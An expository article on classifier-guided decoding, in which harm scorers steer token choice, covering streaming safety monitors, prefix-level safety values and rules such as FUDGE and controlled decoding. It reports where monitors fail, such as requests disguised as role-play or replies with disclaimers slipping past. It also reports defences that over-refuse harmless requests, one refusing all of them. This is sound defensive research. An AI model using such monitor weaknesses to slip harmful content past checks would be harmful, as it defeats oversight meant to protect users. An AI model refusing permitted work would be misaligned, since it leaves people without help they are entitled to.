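# Choosing Tokens by Harmfulness Score: Classifier-Guided Decoding for Safer Language Models

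## How a language model picks each token, and where a harm score enters

Classifier-guided decoding controls what a language model writes as it writes. A language model builds its reply one token, or small piece of text, at a time, choosing each from a list of likely continuations. In classifier-guided decoding, a separate scorer, usually a much smaller model, rates those continuations for harm, and the ratings affect the choice. The technique works without retraining the language model it controls, which is called the base model. Researchers have developed it mainly to keep chat models from helping with dangerous or illegal requests, including jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get past a model's safety training.

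### From a prefix to probabilities

A language model builds text from tokens. A token may be a whole word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a space, and every model has a fixed vocabulary of typically tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, as Hydari and Iqbal explain in *The Token Not Taken* (2026), a tutorial on randomness in AI systems. Decoding is the procedure that picks one token from the vocabulary, appends it to the text and repeats. At each step, the model works from a prefix, which is the prompt plus any reply generated so far.

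The model passes the prefix through its layers and arrives at a hidden state $h$, a vector of numbers that represents the prefix at its last token. The hidden state also carries information from earlier tokens, because the layers mix information across positions. The model then compares $h$ with a learned vector $w_i$ for each token $i$ in the vocabulary and adds a learned offset $b_i$:

$$z_i = w_i \cdot h + b_i$$

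The result $z_i$ is the token's logit, a raw number that can be positive or negative. Hydari and Iqbal work through a toy case with a hidden state of (1.0, 0.5) and a vocabulary of four tokens. The first token's vector is (2.0, 1.0) and its offset is zero, so its logit is 2.0 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 0.5 = 2.5. The other three tokens have logits of 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0.

Logits become probabilities through the softmax function, which makes every number positive and scales the whole set so that it adds up to 1:

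$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

$T$ is the temperature, which the operator sets. At $T = 1$ the four exponentials are about 12.18, 3.86, 2.72 and 0.37. Dividing each by their sum, 19.13, gives the middle column of figures below. A lower temperature shifts probability towards the most likely token, and a higher one spreads it more evenly.

| Token | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
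|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| Token 2 | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| Token 3 | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| Token 4 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

### Picking one token

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws at random, so that at $T = 1$ token 1 comes up about 64 times in 100. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), Holtzman, Buys and colleagues documented a weakness in the pure form of each method, using GPT-2, then the strongest open model. A search for the most probable continuation got stuck repeating the name of a Mexican university. Sampling from the full vocabulary produced gibberish, which they blamed on the "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens that are each very improbable but together come up often.

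The usual remedy is to cut off the tail before drawing. Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most probable tokens. Top-p sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues proposed, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, so it keeps more tokens when the model has many reasonable options. In the toy case, top-k with $k = 2$ keeps tokens 1 and 2 and rescales their probabilities to 0.76 and 0.24. Top-p with $p = 0.9$ also keeps token 3, because the first two probabilities add up to only 0.839. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) gives 0.9 to 0.95 as the usual range for $p$ and notes that practitioners almost always combine temperature with top-k or top-p. Standard sampling means drawing with these settings and no safety score.

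Top-k can also be described as an edit to the logits. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) defines it as setting the logit of every token outside the top $k$ to minus infinity, then applying softmax. So ordinary decoding already changes the logits before drawing a token, and a harm score enters at the same point.

### The scorer and the loop

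A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns a number for how strongly the input belongs to some category. The simplest kind is linear. Given a hidden state $h$, it computes $s = w \cdot h + b$, the same arithmetic as for a logit, as though the vocabulary had one extra entry whose logit measured harm. The score $s$ can be converted to a probability with the function $1/(1+e^{-s})$. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to make the outputs match a set of examples labeled "harmful" or "harmless" as closely as possible. A small classifier that takes the base model's hidden states as input in this way is called a probe. Other scorers use only the text, not the base model's internal states.

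Whatever the scorer, the procedure at each token has four steps.

1. Propose. The base model computes its logits, and the decoder keeps a short list of probable tokens, the candidate set.
2. Score. The scorer takes the prefix extended by each candidate in turn and returns a harmfulness score for each.
3. Combine. A rule merges each candidate's score with its logit or probability. Some rules ignore the probability once a token has made the short list.
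4. Choose and append. The decoder picks a candidate by the combined numbers, adds it to the reply and goes back to step 1, until the model produces its end-of-reply token.

*DIESEL* (Ganon, Zolfi and colleagues, 2024) describes such a loop. Its scorer is a small sentence-embedding model, which maps texts with similar meanings to nearby vectors. It compares the reply so far, plus one candidate token, with plain-language descriptions of unwanted topics such as "violence and violent crimes".

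In an invented example, a user has asked how to steal a car and the reply so far is "The best way is". The four candidates are "by", "to", "not" and "illegal", with the same logits as before, and a scorer gives them harmfulness scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The decoder subtracts twice each score from the matching logit and applies softmax again. The probability of "by" falls from 0.64 to 0.38, while "not" rises from 0.14 to 0.42 and becomes the most likely token. Greedy decoding would now write "not", but sampling would still write "by" more than a third of the time, so the same scores protect less under sampling. If the decoder had kept only the two most likely candidates, it could not have picked "not" at all. Ganon and colleagues note that if $k$, the number of candidates, is too small, the set may contain nothing safe, while a larger set takes more computation to score.

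How far has the intervention moved the model from its own behaviour? The common measure is the KL divergence. For a changed distribution $q$ and the base model's distribution $p$ over the same tokens,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_i q_i \log \frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as $q$ puts more weight on tokens that are unlikely under $p$. In the car example it is about 0.27 with natural logarithms. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026), use this quantity to define the safe distribution closest to the base model. A small divergence means only that the base model might well have written something similar, not that the text is good. That similarity matters because most of these methods are meant to keep the base model's fluency and helpfulness.

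Step 2 also adds most of the extra computation, because a 300-token reply with ten candidates per token needs 3,000 scores. Generation is slow even without scoring, since each token has to wait for the one before it. Speculative decoding, described in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022), reduces this delay. A small, fast model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one parallel run. A drafted token is kept if the large model gives it at least as much probability as the small model did. Otherwise, it is kept with probability equal to the large model's probability divided by the small model's. At the first rejection, the procedure draws a replacement from a corrected distribution and discards the rest of the draft. The output therefore follows the large model's own distribution exactly. In the paper's tests,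 the method made generation two to three times faster on T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model.

That guarantee applies to whichever distribution the check uses. If a harm score has changed that distribution, an exact check also needs the scores for every drafted position, so drafting does not by itself guarantee unchanged output.

### Other places to put a safeguard

Safety training happens earlier and changes the model's weights. Developers train the model on examples of good replies, then adjust it according to people's preferences between replies. Einbinder and colleagues note that this process is expensive, can reduce general ability, and must be repeated whenever the base model or the objective changes. A safety prompt, a standing instruction at the start of the prefix that tells the model to behave responsibly, is far cheaper, but its effect depends on how well the model follows it.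 In *Root Defence Strategies* (2024), Zeng, Shang and colleagues tried the official Llama 2 safety prompt on the chat model Vicuna-7B. The share of harmful requests that the model answered dropped from 89% to 37% on one set and stayed at 16% on another.

A filter on the finished reply can judge the full text, but it can't act until the reply is complete. Einbinder and colleagues point out that blocking a reply also doesn't determine what the user should get instead. The usual substitute is a stock refusal. Steering at each token can redirect a reply while it is still short, but it requires judging unfinished text.

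These families overlap, and papers sometimes classify the same method differently. Zeng and colleagues group SafeDecoding, which raises the probability of refusal wording during generation, with defences that judge the output. Ganon and colleagues classify it as guidance during generation, which describes it better. Safeguards can also be combined. Ganon and colleagues tested DIESEL both on models without safety training and as an extra layer on models that had it.

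### From toxic text to harmful requests

Researchers were adding word lists and classifier scores to the decoding step by 2017 and 2018, before chat models. PPLM, which Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues presented in *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019), made classifier steering of large models well known. Before each token, it changed GPT-2's internal record of the prefix in three to ten small gradient steps to make a classifier's target attribute more likely, then recomputed the next-token probabilities instead of rescoring candidates. A KL term kept the text close to ordinary English. With a one-layer toxicity classifier and the gradient reversed, PPLM reduced the share of toxic continuations from 63.6% to 4.6% on strings built to provoke racist output. On three ordinary prompts, each naming an ethnic or religious group, the share fell from 10% to 6% on one and from 12% to 4% on another,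 but rose from 8% to 10% on the third. Dathathri and colleagues also found that changing the internal record controlled topic and sentiment better than reweighting the output probabilities did. Later safety work has nevertheless largely scored candidates and changed their probabilities, which needs no gradients through the base model; FUDGE, from 2021, is an early example. *Plug-and-Play Conversational Models* (2020) applied PPLM's steering to dialogue. Once chat models were in wide use, the target shifted from offensive wording to compliance with harmful requests, where even a polite reply can be dangerous. Root Defence Strategies, which reorders the top candidates with a small classifier, belongs to this later group.

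### Two error rates and six datasets

A safeguard for chat models can fail in two ways. The compliance rate measures the share of harmful requests the model answers, and the false refusal rate measures the share of harmless requests it refuses. Neither rate means much alone. In tests by Zeng and colleagues, Self-Examination, a defence in which the model checks its own finished reply, cut Llama 2's compliance rate to 0% on all three sets of harmful requests, but it also made the model refuse 100% of the harmless ones. Llama 2 refused 64% of one harmless set even without a defence, so a defended model should always be compared with the same model undefended.

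Zeng and colleagues drew five replies per request. They used Llama Guard, a safety classifier, to judge the replies to harmful requests, and searched for stock phrases to detect refusals of harmless ones. A phrase search takes little compute and is repeatable, but it will miss refusals in unusual words. Steering tends to produce such refusals, so the search could make a steering method look better than it is.

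Six datasets recur in this literature.

- AdvBench contains instructions that ask for harmful or illegal help, and researchers use it heavily to test jailbreaks.
- HEx-PHI contains harmful instructions sorted by the kinds of use that AI companies' policies prohibit.
- MaliciousInstruct contains questions with plainly malicious intent, from a study of jailbreaks that work by changing the sampling settings.
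- XSTest contains safe prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about stealing a car in a video game, along with unsafe counterparts.
- BeaverTails contains questions paired with answers, with human labels for whether each answer is harmful and in what way.
- HH-RLHF contains pairs of assistant replies from Anthropic, with a record of which one a person preferred for helpfulness or harmlessness.

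Researchers mostly use AdvBench, HEx-PHI and MaliciousInstruct to measure compliance, and the safe half of XSTest to measure false refusals. BeaverTails and HH-RLHF are large enough to train scorers as well as test them. In tests by Zeng and colleagues, the same undefended Vicuna-7B complied with 89% of the HEx-PHI requests, 22% of AdvBench and 16% of MaliciousInstruct, so rates from different sets are not interchangeable.

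## What a harmfulness score for an unfinished reply measures

A harmfulness score for an unfinished reply can stand for three different things:

- The text so far is harmful: the reply already contains something dangerous or abusive.
- The request is harmful: the user wants something the model shouldn't provide, whatever the model ends up writing.
- The finished reply will probably be harmful, even if nothing in it is harmful yet.

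*Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a reply that begins "To build a bomb, first you must". The reply contains no instructions yet, so a scorer that judges only the text so far may pass it. A scorer that forecasts the harmfulness of the finished reply should already give a high score if most continuations would supply the instructions. Steering requires the forecast because, if the score rises only once harmful text appears, the decoder has already written some of it.

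### The safety value

Einbinder and colleagues define the forecast as a probability. Let $x$ be the prompt, $y_{1:t}$ the first $t$ tokens of the reply and $\pi$ the base model. The safety value is

$$V(x, y_{1:t}) = P_\pi(\text{the finished reply is safe} \mid x, y_{1:t})$$

One could estimate $V$ by letting the base model finish the reply 100 times from the same prefix and having a judge mark each result safe or unsafe. If 80 are safe, $V$ is about 0.8, and the harmfulness score, $1 - V$, is about 0.2.

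$V$ therefore depends on the judge's standards and on the base model, including its sampling settings. The same half-sentence can have a high value under a model that usually continues it to a safe ending and a low one under a model without safety training. The definition also assumes that the base model writes the rest of the reply without intervention. If a decoder keeps intervening, the true chance of a safe ending will differ from $V$.

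The value at one step equals the average of the values one token later, weighted by how likely the base model is to pick each token $v$:

$$V(x, y_{1:t}) = \sum_v \pi(v \mid x, y_{1:t})\, V(x, y_{1:t}, v)$$

This holds because every finished reply continues with exactly one next token. The chance of a safe ending is the chance of picking "by" times the chance of a safe ending after "by", plus the same product for every other token. The chance of a safe ending is therefore a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value.

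In the car-theft example, the candidates "by", "to", "not" and "illegal" had probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. Suppose they are the whole vocabulary and their safety values are 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9. The value before the choice is the average of these, weighted by probability, which is 0.064 + 0.040 + 0.128 + 0.017, or about 0.25. It rises to 0.9 if "not" is drawn and falls to 0.1 if "by" is drawn.

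At least one token in the vocabulary must therefore keep $V$ level or raise it, though a short candidate set may leave that token out. Big drops from a high value must also be rare. If $V$ is 0.99, the tokens that would lower it to 0.5 or below can have a combined probability of at most 2%. These facts hold for the true $V$, but a trained scorer only estimates it, and Einbinder and colleagues point out that the estimate may not satisfy the averaging property.

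### Cases that pull the meanings apart

The table gives the correct answer to each question for three unfinished replies. The first and third replies respond to a user who wants to steal a car, and the second responds to a user whose program has frozen.

| Reply so far | Text so far harmful? | Request harmful? | Finished reply probably harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The best way of stealing a car is" | Not yet | Yes | Depends on the base model |
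| "To kill a process, open a terminal and" | No | No | No |
| "I can't help you steal a car, because" | No | Yes | No |

A reply that begins "The best way of stealing a car is" can continue with advice or with "something I won't explain". Which one follows depends on how the base model tends to continue the text, so even a careful reader can't tell from those words alone.

Scorers that react to single words flag "kill a process" as harmful, though it is ordinary computing language for stopping a program. Kavumba and colleagues tested for this error with XSTest-Resp, a set of replies that includes harmless ones worded much like unsafe requests. The 8-billion-parameter version of their detector, StreamGuard, wrongly flagged 4.5% of the harmless replies, and the 0.3-billion-parameter version wrongly flagged 11.6%. The small version's higher error rate is a problem for steering, because small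 scorers are more practical when many candidates have to be scored.

A refusal that names the harmful topic is hard to score because both its wording and the request look harmful. A scorer that measures similarity to listed topics, as DIESEL's does, may rate such a refusal as close to the topic the model declined to discuss.

A reply can also start out harmless and turn harmful. *From Judgment to Interference*, by Li, Sheng and colleagues, quotes a reply that opens by saying poaching is illegal and damages local communities. It continues "However, for those who are determined to pursue this criminal activity" and offers a step-by-step guide. The opening sounds disapproving, and "However" is harmless in itself, but a good forecast should change sharply around that word.

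### What each kind of training label teaches

The easiest labels to collect mark whole prompts as harmful or harmless, and *Root Defence Strategies* trains its classifier this way. A scorer trained on such labels learns to recognise dangerous requests, but its scores are a poor guide to what a particular model will write. In *ForeSight*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had two models answer the same 550 harmful prompts from the HarmEval benchmark, and three judge models voted on each reply. All three judges called 159 of Llama-3.1-8B's replies harmful but only 9 of Qwen3-8B's, even though a prompt label would be the same for both models.

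Another method is to label the finished reply and give every prefix the same label. Kavumba and colleagues attribute this approach to Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's safeguard against jailbreaks. They object that it marks openings such as "I", "The" and "This" as unsafe whenever they begin an unsafe reply.

The objection is weaker than it sounds, because "I" also begins many safe replies, and those copies are labeled "safe". A classifier that fits the mixture well will give "I" a score equal to the share of replies beginning with "I" that turned out unsafe. If the replies came from the base model, that share estimates $1 - V$. Each copied label is then a noisy but unbiased estimate from a single continuation. The labels are biased when the replies come from other models, or when the dataset contains a much larger share of harmful replies than the base model would write. Kavumba and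 colleagues didn't compare StreamGuard with Constitutional Classifiers, because Anthropic hasn't released that system.

StreamGuard reduces the noise by averaging over several continuations, known as rollouts. For each selected prefix, Kavumba and colleagues drew four continuations from each of four models, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen2.5. A safety classifier scored all 16, and the average score became the training target. If the verdicts are yes or no, this average has a standard error of up to 0.125, so each label is still rough. The target also isn't the safety value of any one model, because it averages over four.

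A detector's performance depends on which model generates the rollouts it is trained on. On 813 unsafe replies, Kavumba and colleagues counted how often a detector flagged the reply before the end of the sentence that human or machine annotators had marked as unsafe. A detector trained only on Llama 3 8B rollouts did so 93.8% of the time, compared with 85.9% for one trained only on Qwen2.5 7B rollouts. The Llama version also flagged slightly more harmless replies on XSTest-Resp, 5.2% against 4.4%. Training on the highest rollout score instead of the average raised timely detections from 92.6% to 95.1% and false alarms from 4.5% to 6.8%. A detector trained this way estimates something closer to a worst case than to $1 - V$.

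Qwen3Guard-Stream, the main detector compared with StreamGuard in these tests, is trained to find where a reply first turns unsafe. Its training labels mark every prefix before that point as safe and every later one as unsafe or controversial, so each label describes the text so far. Its strict 8B version flagged 89.9% of the unsafe replies in time and missed 7.9%, while StreamGuard flagged 92.6% in time and missed 4.9%. StreamGuard's forecasting may not explain all of this modest gain, because the two detectors also differ in their underlying models and training data. In 91% of the test replies, the sentence marked as unsafe was the first one, so the test provides little evidence about harm that appears later in a reply.

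Labels can also go on individual tokens. Li and colleagues used them to train the Streaming Content Monitor, which follows a reply as the model writes it and can stop it partway. For this they built FineHarm, a set of about 29,000 prompts with replies. They first looked for words that an uncensored model found much more likely than its safety-trained version did, then asked a strong model to point out the harmful words. Neither gave labels they considered reasonable, so they settled on a rule:

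1. A language model labels each sentence of a reply as harmful or harmless.
2. The researchers drop replies whose sentence labels contradict the label of the whole reply.
3. In each harmful sentence, the content words, such as nouns, verbs and adjectives, get the label "harmful". All other words get "harmless".

In the sentence "Then break the window" from a burglary guide, "break" and "window" would count as harmful, and "then" and "the" would not. These labels mostly describe the current sentence, but predicting them takes a little forecasting because an early noun's label depends on the full sentence, which the monitor hasn't processed yet.

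To make the monitor look further ahead, Li and colleagues trained it with a second output that judges the whole reply from its last token, and removed that output after training. The total loss has three parts:

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{token}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{reply}} + \beta L_{\text{logic}}$$

The first two penalise wrong labels for tokens and for whole replies, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance. The third enforces a rule of consistency: if the reply is harmful, at least one token should be. With $c$ as the predicted harmfulness of the reply and $m$ as the highest score of any token,

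$$L_{\text{logic}} = -\log(1 - c + c\,m)$$

If $c$ is 0.9 and no token scores above 0.1, the penalty is 1.66. If one token reaches 0.9, the penalty falls to 0.09. When $c$ is zero, the penalty is zero however high the token scores are, so the token labels have to keep scores low in harmless replies.

*ShieldHead* (Xuan, Mao and colleagues, 2025) also combines labels for tokens and for sentences. It is a probe on the base model's last layer that runs while the model calculates its logits. Xuan and colleagues report that it takes less than a millisecond, about 300 times faster than earlier moderators built on separate language models. They describe its task as finding risks in text already written, so its speed alone doesn't show that it can predict harm in the rest of a reply.

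### Reward models that learned from finished replies

Many steering methods borrow their scorer from preference training. A reward model $r$ learns from pairs of finished replies to the same prompt, a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$, by minimising the Bradley-Terry loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(y_w) - r(y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

The loss shrinks as the preferred reply's score rises further above the other's. ARGS, a decoding method from 2024, applies a reward model of this kind to every prefix. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is unsound because the training doesn't constrain the scores of prefixes.

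The proof treats a reply's reward as the sum of contributions from its tokens, but training constrains only the total. If a four-token reply should have a reward of 2, the contributions could be 0.5 each; 0, 0, 0 and 2; or 5, −5, 5 and −3. All three sets fit the training data equally well. With the second set, the reward gives no guidance until the last token, so the decoder follows the base model until then. With the third, the prefix scores rise and fall arbitrarily.

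The theorem establishes what the training permits, not what a network will learn. A real network uses the same weights for prefixes and finished replies, and finished replies come in many lengths, so some sensible behaviour could carry over to prefixes. Rashid and colleagues' results suggest that it does. When they used GPT2-large to summarise Reddit posts, ARGS achieved an average reward of 1.57 according to a separate reward model, against −0.11 for top-k sampling, and arbitrary prefix scores would be very unlikely to produce that improvement.

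Rashid and colleagues also compared a full-reply reward model's choices with people's. They took 40 pairs of summaries, cut a quarter of them at 25% of their length, a quarter at 50% and a quarter at 75%, and left the rest whole. Two people picked the more promising summary in each pair. The reward model agreed with them on 80% of the whole pairs but on only 50%, 43% and 50% of the shortened ones, which is about chance. The evidence is thin because there were only around ten pairs at each length, and fewer after the researchers removed ties. People may also disagree about which of two unfinished summaries is going better.

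The remedy is to train on prefixes as well. Rashid and colleagues cut each pair of replies at many lengths and assume that a winner's prefix beats a loser's prefix. They prove that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the scores of two prefixes $a$ and $b$ then satisfy

$$\sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big) = P(\text{the reply that began with } a \text{ wins} \mid a, b)$$

This is label copying applied to pairs, and it produces a forecast for the same reason. The forecast is about replies like those in the preference data, whoever wrote them, so one scorer can be used with many base models. Controlled Decoding, a rival method, trains its prefix scorer on rollouts from the base model, so the scorer has to be retrained for each new base model.

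In the summary task, the version trained on prefixes reached an average reward of 2.36, compared with 1.57 for ARGS. Part of this lead came from sampling, since ARGS always takes the top-scoring token. With the same greedy choice, the prefix-trained version reached 2.06, still well above ARGS. Controlled Decoding scored only 0.32, so a scorer fitted to the base model is not necessarily the better guide. HH-RLHF is a more relevant test for safety because its preferences concern helpfulness and harmlessness. There the prefix-trained version did slightly better than ARGS on average, but the difference was not statistically significant ($p = 0.46$).

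Safety classifiers have the same mismatch, and Li and colleagues measured it on a larger scale. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to classify finished replies in FineHarm, then ran it on every prefix. Its macro F1 fell from 0.93 on finished replies to 0.79 on prefixes. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct (precision) with the share of harmful replies caught (recall), and macro F1 averages this over the harmful and harmless classes. When the classifier runs on every prefix, each token of a harmless reply is another chance for a false alarm. Only 68% of its alarms were correct, down from 92%, though it caught 98% of the harmful replies, up from 92%.

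### How early the signal appears

The Streaming Content Monitor avoids most of that loss. Its three versions, with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, reached macro F1 scores of 0.956, 0.979 and 0.975 on FineHarm's test replies. Each stops a reply once $k$ tokens have scored above a threshold, with $k$ chosen between 1 and 10 on separate data. Raising $k$ from 1 to 10 reduced false alarms but increased misses, with precision rising from about 0.84 to 0.98 and recall falling from about 0.99 to 0.91.

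On average, the monitor stopped harmful replies after 18% of their tokens. It caught about half of them within the first 10% and more than 80% within the first 30%. The average covers only the replies it stopped, because the monitor has to check a harmless reply to the end before clearing it. The test replies went through the same labeling rule as the training replies, which drops any with contradictory labels, so performance on messier text could well be lower.

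ForeSight, by Wang and colleagues, predicts whether a finished reply will be harmful from the base model's hidden states just after the reply's first token. At each layer, a linear classifier picks out the most informative numbers in the hidden state, and a clustering step then averages those that rise and fall together. These two steps reduced 92,160 numbers to 648 for Llama-3.1-8B on HarmEval. A small neural network uses the result to make the prediction. The three judge models supplied the labels, and Wang and colleagues kept only the replies on which all three agreed.

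Across five benchmarks, ForeSight's average F1 was 0.73 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.77 for Qwen3-8B. In most settings it beat general language models and safety classifiers that were given the prompt and the first ten tokens of the reply, though these had not been retrained for the task. ForeSight also predicted better from the hidden state after the first token than from the state before it, so its predictions don't depend on the prompt alone.

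Some of the individual figures are based on very few harmful replies. Qwen3-8B gave only nine unanimously harmful replies on HarmEval, and ForeSight scored an F1 of 0.83 with 98.94% accuracy there. If F1 is an average over the two classes, those figures match a test set of 94 replies with a single harmful one, which ForeSight flagged along with one safe reply. A baseline classifier had the same accuracy but an F1 of 0.50, the result of never flagging anything.

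ForeSight also transfers poorly to new data. Trained on one benchmark and tested on the other four, it averaged between 0.42 and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the training set. Keeping only replies with unanimous labels also makes the task easier, and it removed 142 of that model's 550 replies on CatQA, another of the benchmarks. Wang and colleagues found that false alarms tended to occur when the model replied safely or evasively to a sensitive prompt. The misses included harmful replies with disclaimers and requests disguised as role-play. In both kinds of error, the score seems to depend on how the conversation looks rather than on whether the reply is harmful.

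### Why good detection may not rank tokens well

A scorer can work well for detection and still be useless for decoding, because detection involves comparing different replies, usually to different requests, whereas decoding involves comparing continuations of the same prefix.

A detector can score fairly well on FineHarm from the prompt alone. Of the dataset's harmful replies, 12,677 answer harmful prompts and only 160 answer harmless ones. Of its harmless replies, 6,091 answer harmful prompts and 10,154 answer harmless ones. By these counts, a rule that flags every reply to a harmful prompt, without looking at the reply, would have a macro F1 of about 0.78. The Streaming Content Monitor does much better.

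Such a rule can't steer anything. It gives every candidate at a given step the same score $s$, and subtracting the same amount $\lambda s$ from every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged:

$$\frac{e^{z_i - \lambda s}}{\sum_j e^{z_j - \lambda s}} = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Only the differences between candidates' scores matter when choosing a token, and most of these are small. Choosing "a" instead of "the" rarely changes whether a reply ends safely. A scorer with an error of 0.1 may easily distinguish a reply about car theft from one about cooking, but may misorder two candidates whose true values are 0.70 and 0.75.

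Token-level labels are also risky because they can reward delay. FineHarm labels articles and conjunctions as harmless even in the middle of a harmful sentence, so a decoder that ranked candidates by such a score might choose "the" over a noun whenever it could, then write the noun one step later. Unlikely candidates are a problem for any scorer, since training text contains few prefixes that the base model seldom writes, and steering would often have to choose them.

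A direct test would take one prefix, add each candidate token in turn, let the base model finish the reply many times from each, and compare the share of safe endings with the scorer's ranking. Wang and colleagues' closest experiment is a small trial with 25 HarmEval prompts to which Llama-3.1-8B had given harmful replies. They redrew the first token until ForeSight predicted low risk, or took the lowest-risk token if none passed. ForeSight found a low-risk token in 21 cases, and 17 of the final replies were safe. They call this a preliminary check and report no comparison with redrawing the first token at random. Some of the 17 replies might have been safe with a random redraw too, because the prompts were selected for having harmful original replies.

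## Rules that turn scores into a token choice

After a scorer rates the candidate tokens, the decoder needs a rule for weighing each rating against the base model's preference. Four rules recur in this literature. The first multiplies each token's probability by its safety value, and the second multiplies it by an exponential of that value. The third adds a weighted safety score to the base model's preference and picks the token with the largest total. The fourth picks the safest candidate regardless of its probability.

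An invented example shows how much the results of the four rules can differ. The user again wants to steal a car, and the base model's candidates are the same four words as before, with new probabilities. The safety values are exact.

| Candidate | Probability | Safety value |
|---|---|---|
| "to" | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| "by" | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| "not" | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| "illegal" | 0.05 | 0.98 |

The safety value before the choice is about 0.34.

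### Multiplying by the chance of a safe ending

FUDGE, short for Future Discriminators for Generation, takes its rule from Bayes' rule. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, asked how likely each next token would be if one already knew that the finished text would have some desired attribute. With safety as the attribute, the answer for token $v$ is

$$P(v \mid \text{prefix}, \text{safe}) = \pi(v \mid \text{prefix}) \times \frac{V(\text{prefix}, v)}{V(\text{prefix})}$$

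The fraction is the safety value after the token divided by the value before it, so a token that is safer than average becomes more likely. For "not" the fraction is 0.95/0.34, or 2.8, which raises its probability from 0.10 to 0.28. "To" drops from 0.60 to 0.35, "by" drops to 0.22, and "illegal" rises to 0.14. The denominator is the same for every candidate, so the decoder can leave it out and simply add $\log V$ to each logit before applying softmax.

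Writing "to" more than a third of the time looks weak for a safety rule, but the rule acts again at every later token. Over a whole reply of $T$ tokens the fractions multiply, and all the intermediate values cancel:

$$\frac{V_1}{V_0}\cdot\frac{V_2}{V_1}\cdots\frac{V_T}{V_{T-1}} = \frac{V_T}{V_0}$$

$V_T$ is 1 for a finished reply that is safe and 0 for one that isn't. With exact values, the decoder would never finish an unsafe reply, and it would write the safe ones in the same relative proportions as the base model. Generating complete replies and discarding the unsafe ones gives the same result, but Yang and Klein note that this can be very inefficient. They also say that FUDGE can't guarantee the desired attribute in practice, because its classifier only approximates the true probability and scores only the 200 likeliest tokens at each step.

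Yang and Klein tested the rule on poetry, topic control and translation, not on safety. For the first two tasks, they used GPT2-Medium as the base model and small recurrent networks as scorers. They trained the scorers on prefixes from 10 million passages generated by GPT2-Medium.

In the poetry task, the model was given the first line of the closing couplet of each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets and had to write a second line that rhymed, kept to iambic pentameter and ended a sentence. FUDGE used one scorer per requirement and added all three log-probabilities to the logits, which assumes that the requirements are independent given the text so far. An automatic checker passed 44% of FUDGE's lines, 21% of those from a version of GPT2-Medium fine-tuned for the task, and none from PPLM or the unsteered model. Shakespeare's own lines passed only 45% of the time, mostly because the checker rejects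 loose rhymes and archaic pronunciation. Steering reduced fluency, lowering the average grammaticality score from 0.52 to 0.44.

In the topic task, each method generated 420 passages of 80 tokens on subjects such as space and politics, guided by a list of topic words. FUDGE's passages contained an average of 0.59 related words that were not on the list, compared with 0.48 for PPLM and 0.22 for the unsteered model. Human raters found 74% of FUDGE's passages on topic, compared with 45% of PPLM's, and rated FUDGE's passages slightly more fluent.

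A simpler baseline in this task added a fixed amount to the logit of every word on the list, without any forecast. On a trial topic, a bonus of 4 produced 0.57 list words per passage and left the vocabulary fairly varied. A bonus of 8 produced 1.90, but the text became extremely repetitive, and distinct words fell from 33% of all words to 4%. Perplexity, which measures how hard text is for a language model to predict, improved from 34.7 to 14.5 because repeated words are easy to predict. A fixed bonus for cautious words such as "illegal" could plausibly fail in the same way.

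Yang and Klein used FUDGE to steer a Spanish-to-English translation model towards formal English. Formality, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.45 to 0.51, and BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, rose from 17.0 to 18.0. Rewriting the finished translation with a separate style model raised formality to 0.96 but cut BLEU to 7.9, since the rewriting often lost the meaning. FUDGE raised formality less but preserved the content, because it still used the translation model's own probabilities to choose each token.

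### The best trade between safety and closeness

Bayes' rule has no strength setting. Yang and Klein note that one could multiply the scorer's output by a constant, but the result would no longer be the conditional probability that they derived. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, started instead from an explicit trade. They looked for the next-token distribution $q$ that gains the most expected value for the least KL divergence from the base model. Up to a constant, their objective is

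$$J(q) = \lambda \sum_v q_v V_v - \sum_v q_v \log\frac{q_v}{\pi_v}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much divergence a gain in value is worth. To find the best $q$, define a new distribution, the exponential tilt of the base model:

$$\pi^{\lambda}_v = \frac{\pi_v\, e^{\lambda V_v}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_v \pi_v\, e^{\lambda V_v}$$

Taking logarithms gives $\lambda V_v = \log \pi^{\lambda}_v - \log \pi_v + \log Z$. Putting this into the objective cancels the $\log \pi_v$ terms and leaves

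$$J(q) = \log Z - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi^{\lambda})$$

$\log Z$ does not depend on $q$, so the best $q$ is the one that makes the KL divergence zero. This is the tilted distribution, which the decoder produces by adding $\lambda V$ to each logit.

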